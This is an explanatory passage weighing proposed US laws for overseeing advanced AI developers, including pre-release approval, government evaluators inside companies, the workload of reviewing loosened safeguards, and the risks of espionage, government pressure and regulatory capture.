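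- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Approval before release would let a regulator examine a model's initial safeguards. It would do little about a threshold the company raises a month later, unless the approval specified the settings and required permission to loosen them. Evaluators inside the company could do more about such changes if they had access to the live configuration. They would also be easier for a worried employee to reach than an official in another city.

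The burden of evaluation depends mostly on what the evaluators examine. If a company loosens its safeguards 200 times a year and an evaluator spends half a day on each change, the work takes 100 days, less than half of one person's working year. Testing every new model thoroughly would require a much larger staff, and waiting for approval could delay useful products. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in an industry that retunes its safeguards so often.

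A more serious objection is that evaluators with access to classifier rules and exemption lists would become targets for spies, and could leak or sell what they learned. The government is also a customer that wants its own exemptions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Officials who could block a company's next model would have strong leverage to press it for quiet exemptions. They would find it harder to use an evaluator for this purpose if the evaluator reported to Congress as well as to the Commerce Department.

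Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar rules in November, including evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The concern is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because large companies can afford compliance staff that a new competitor can't. Limiting the duties to large developers, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue test, would reduce the burden on newcomers.

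Capture can also happen after a law passes. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers every day may come to trust them too readily, or hope to be hired by them. Rotating evaluators between companies and restricting where they can work afterward would reduce this risk.
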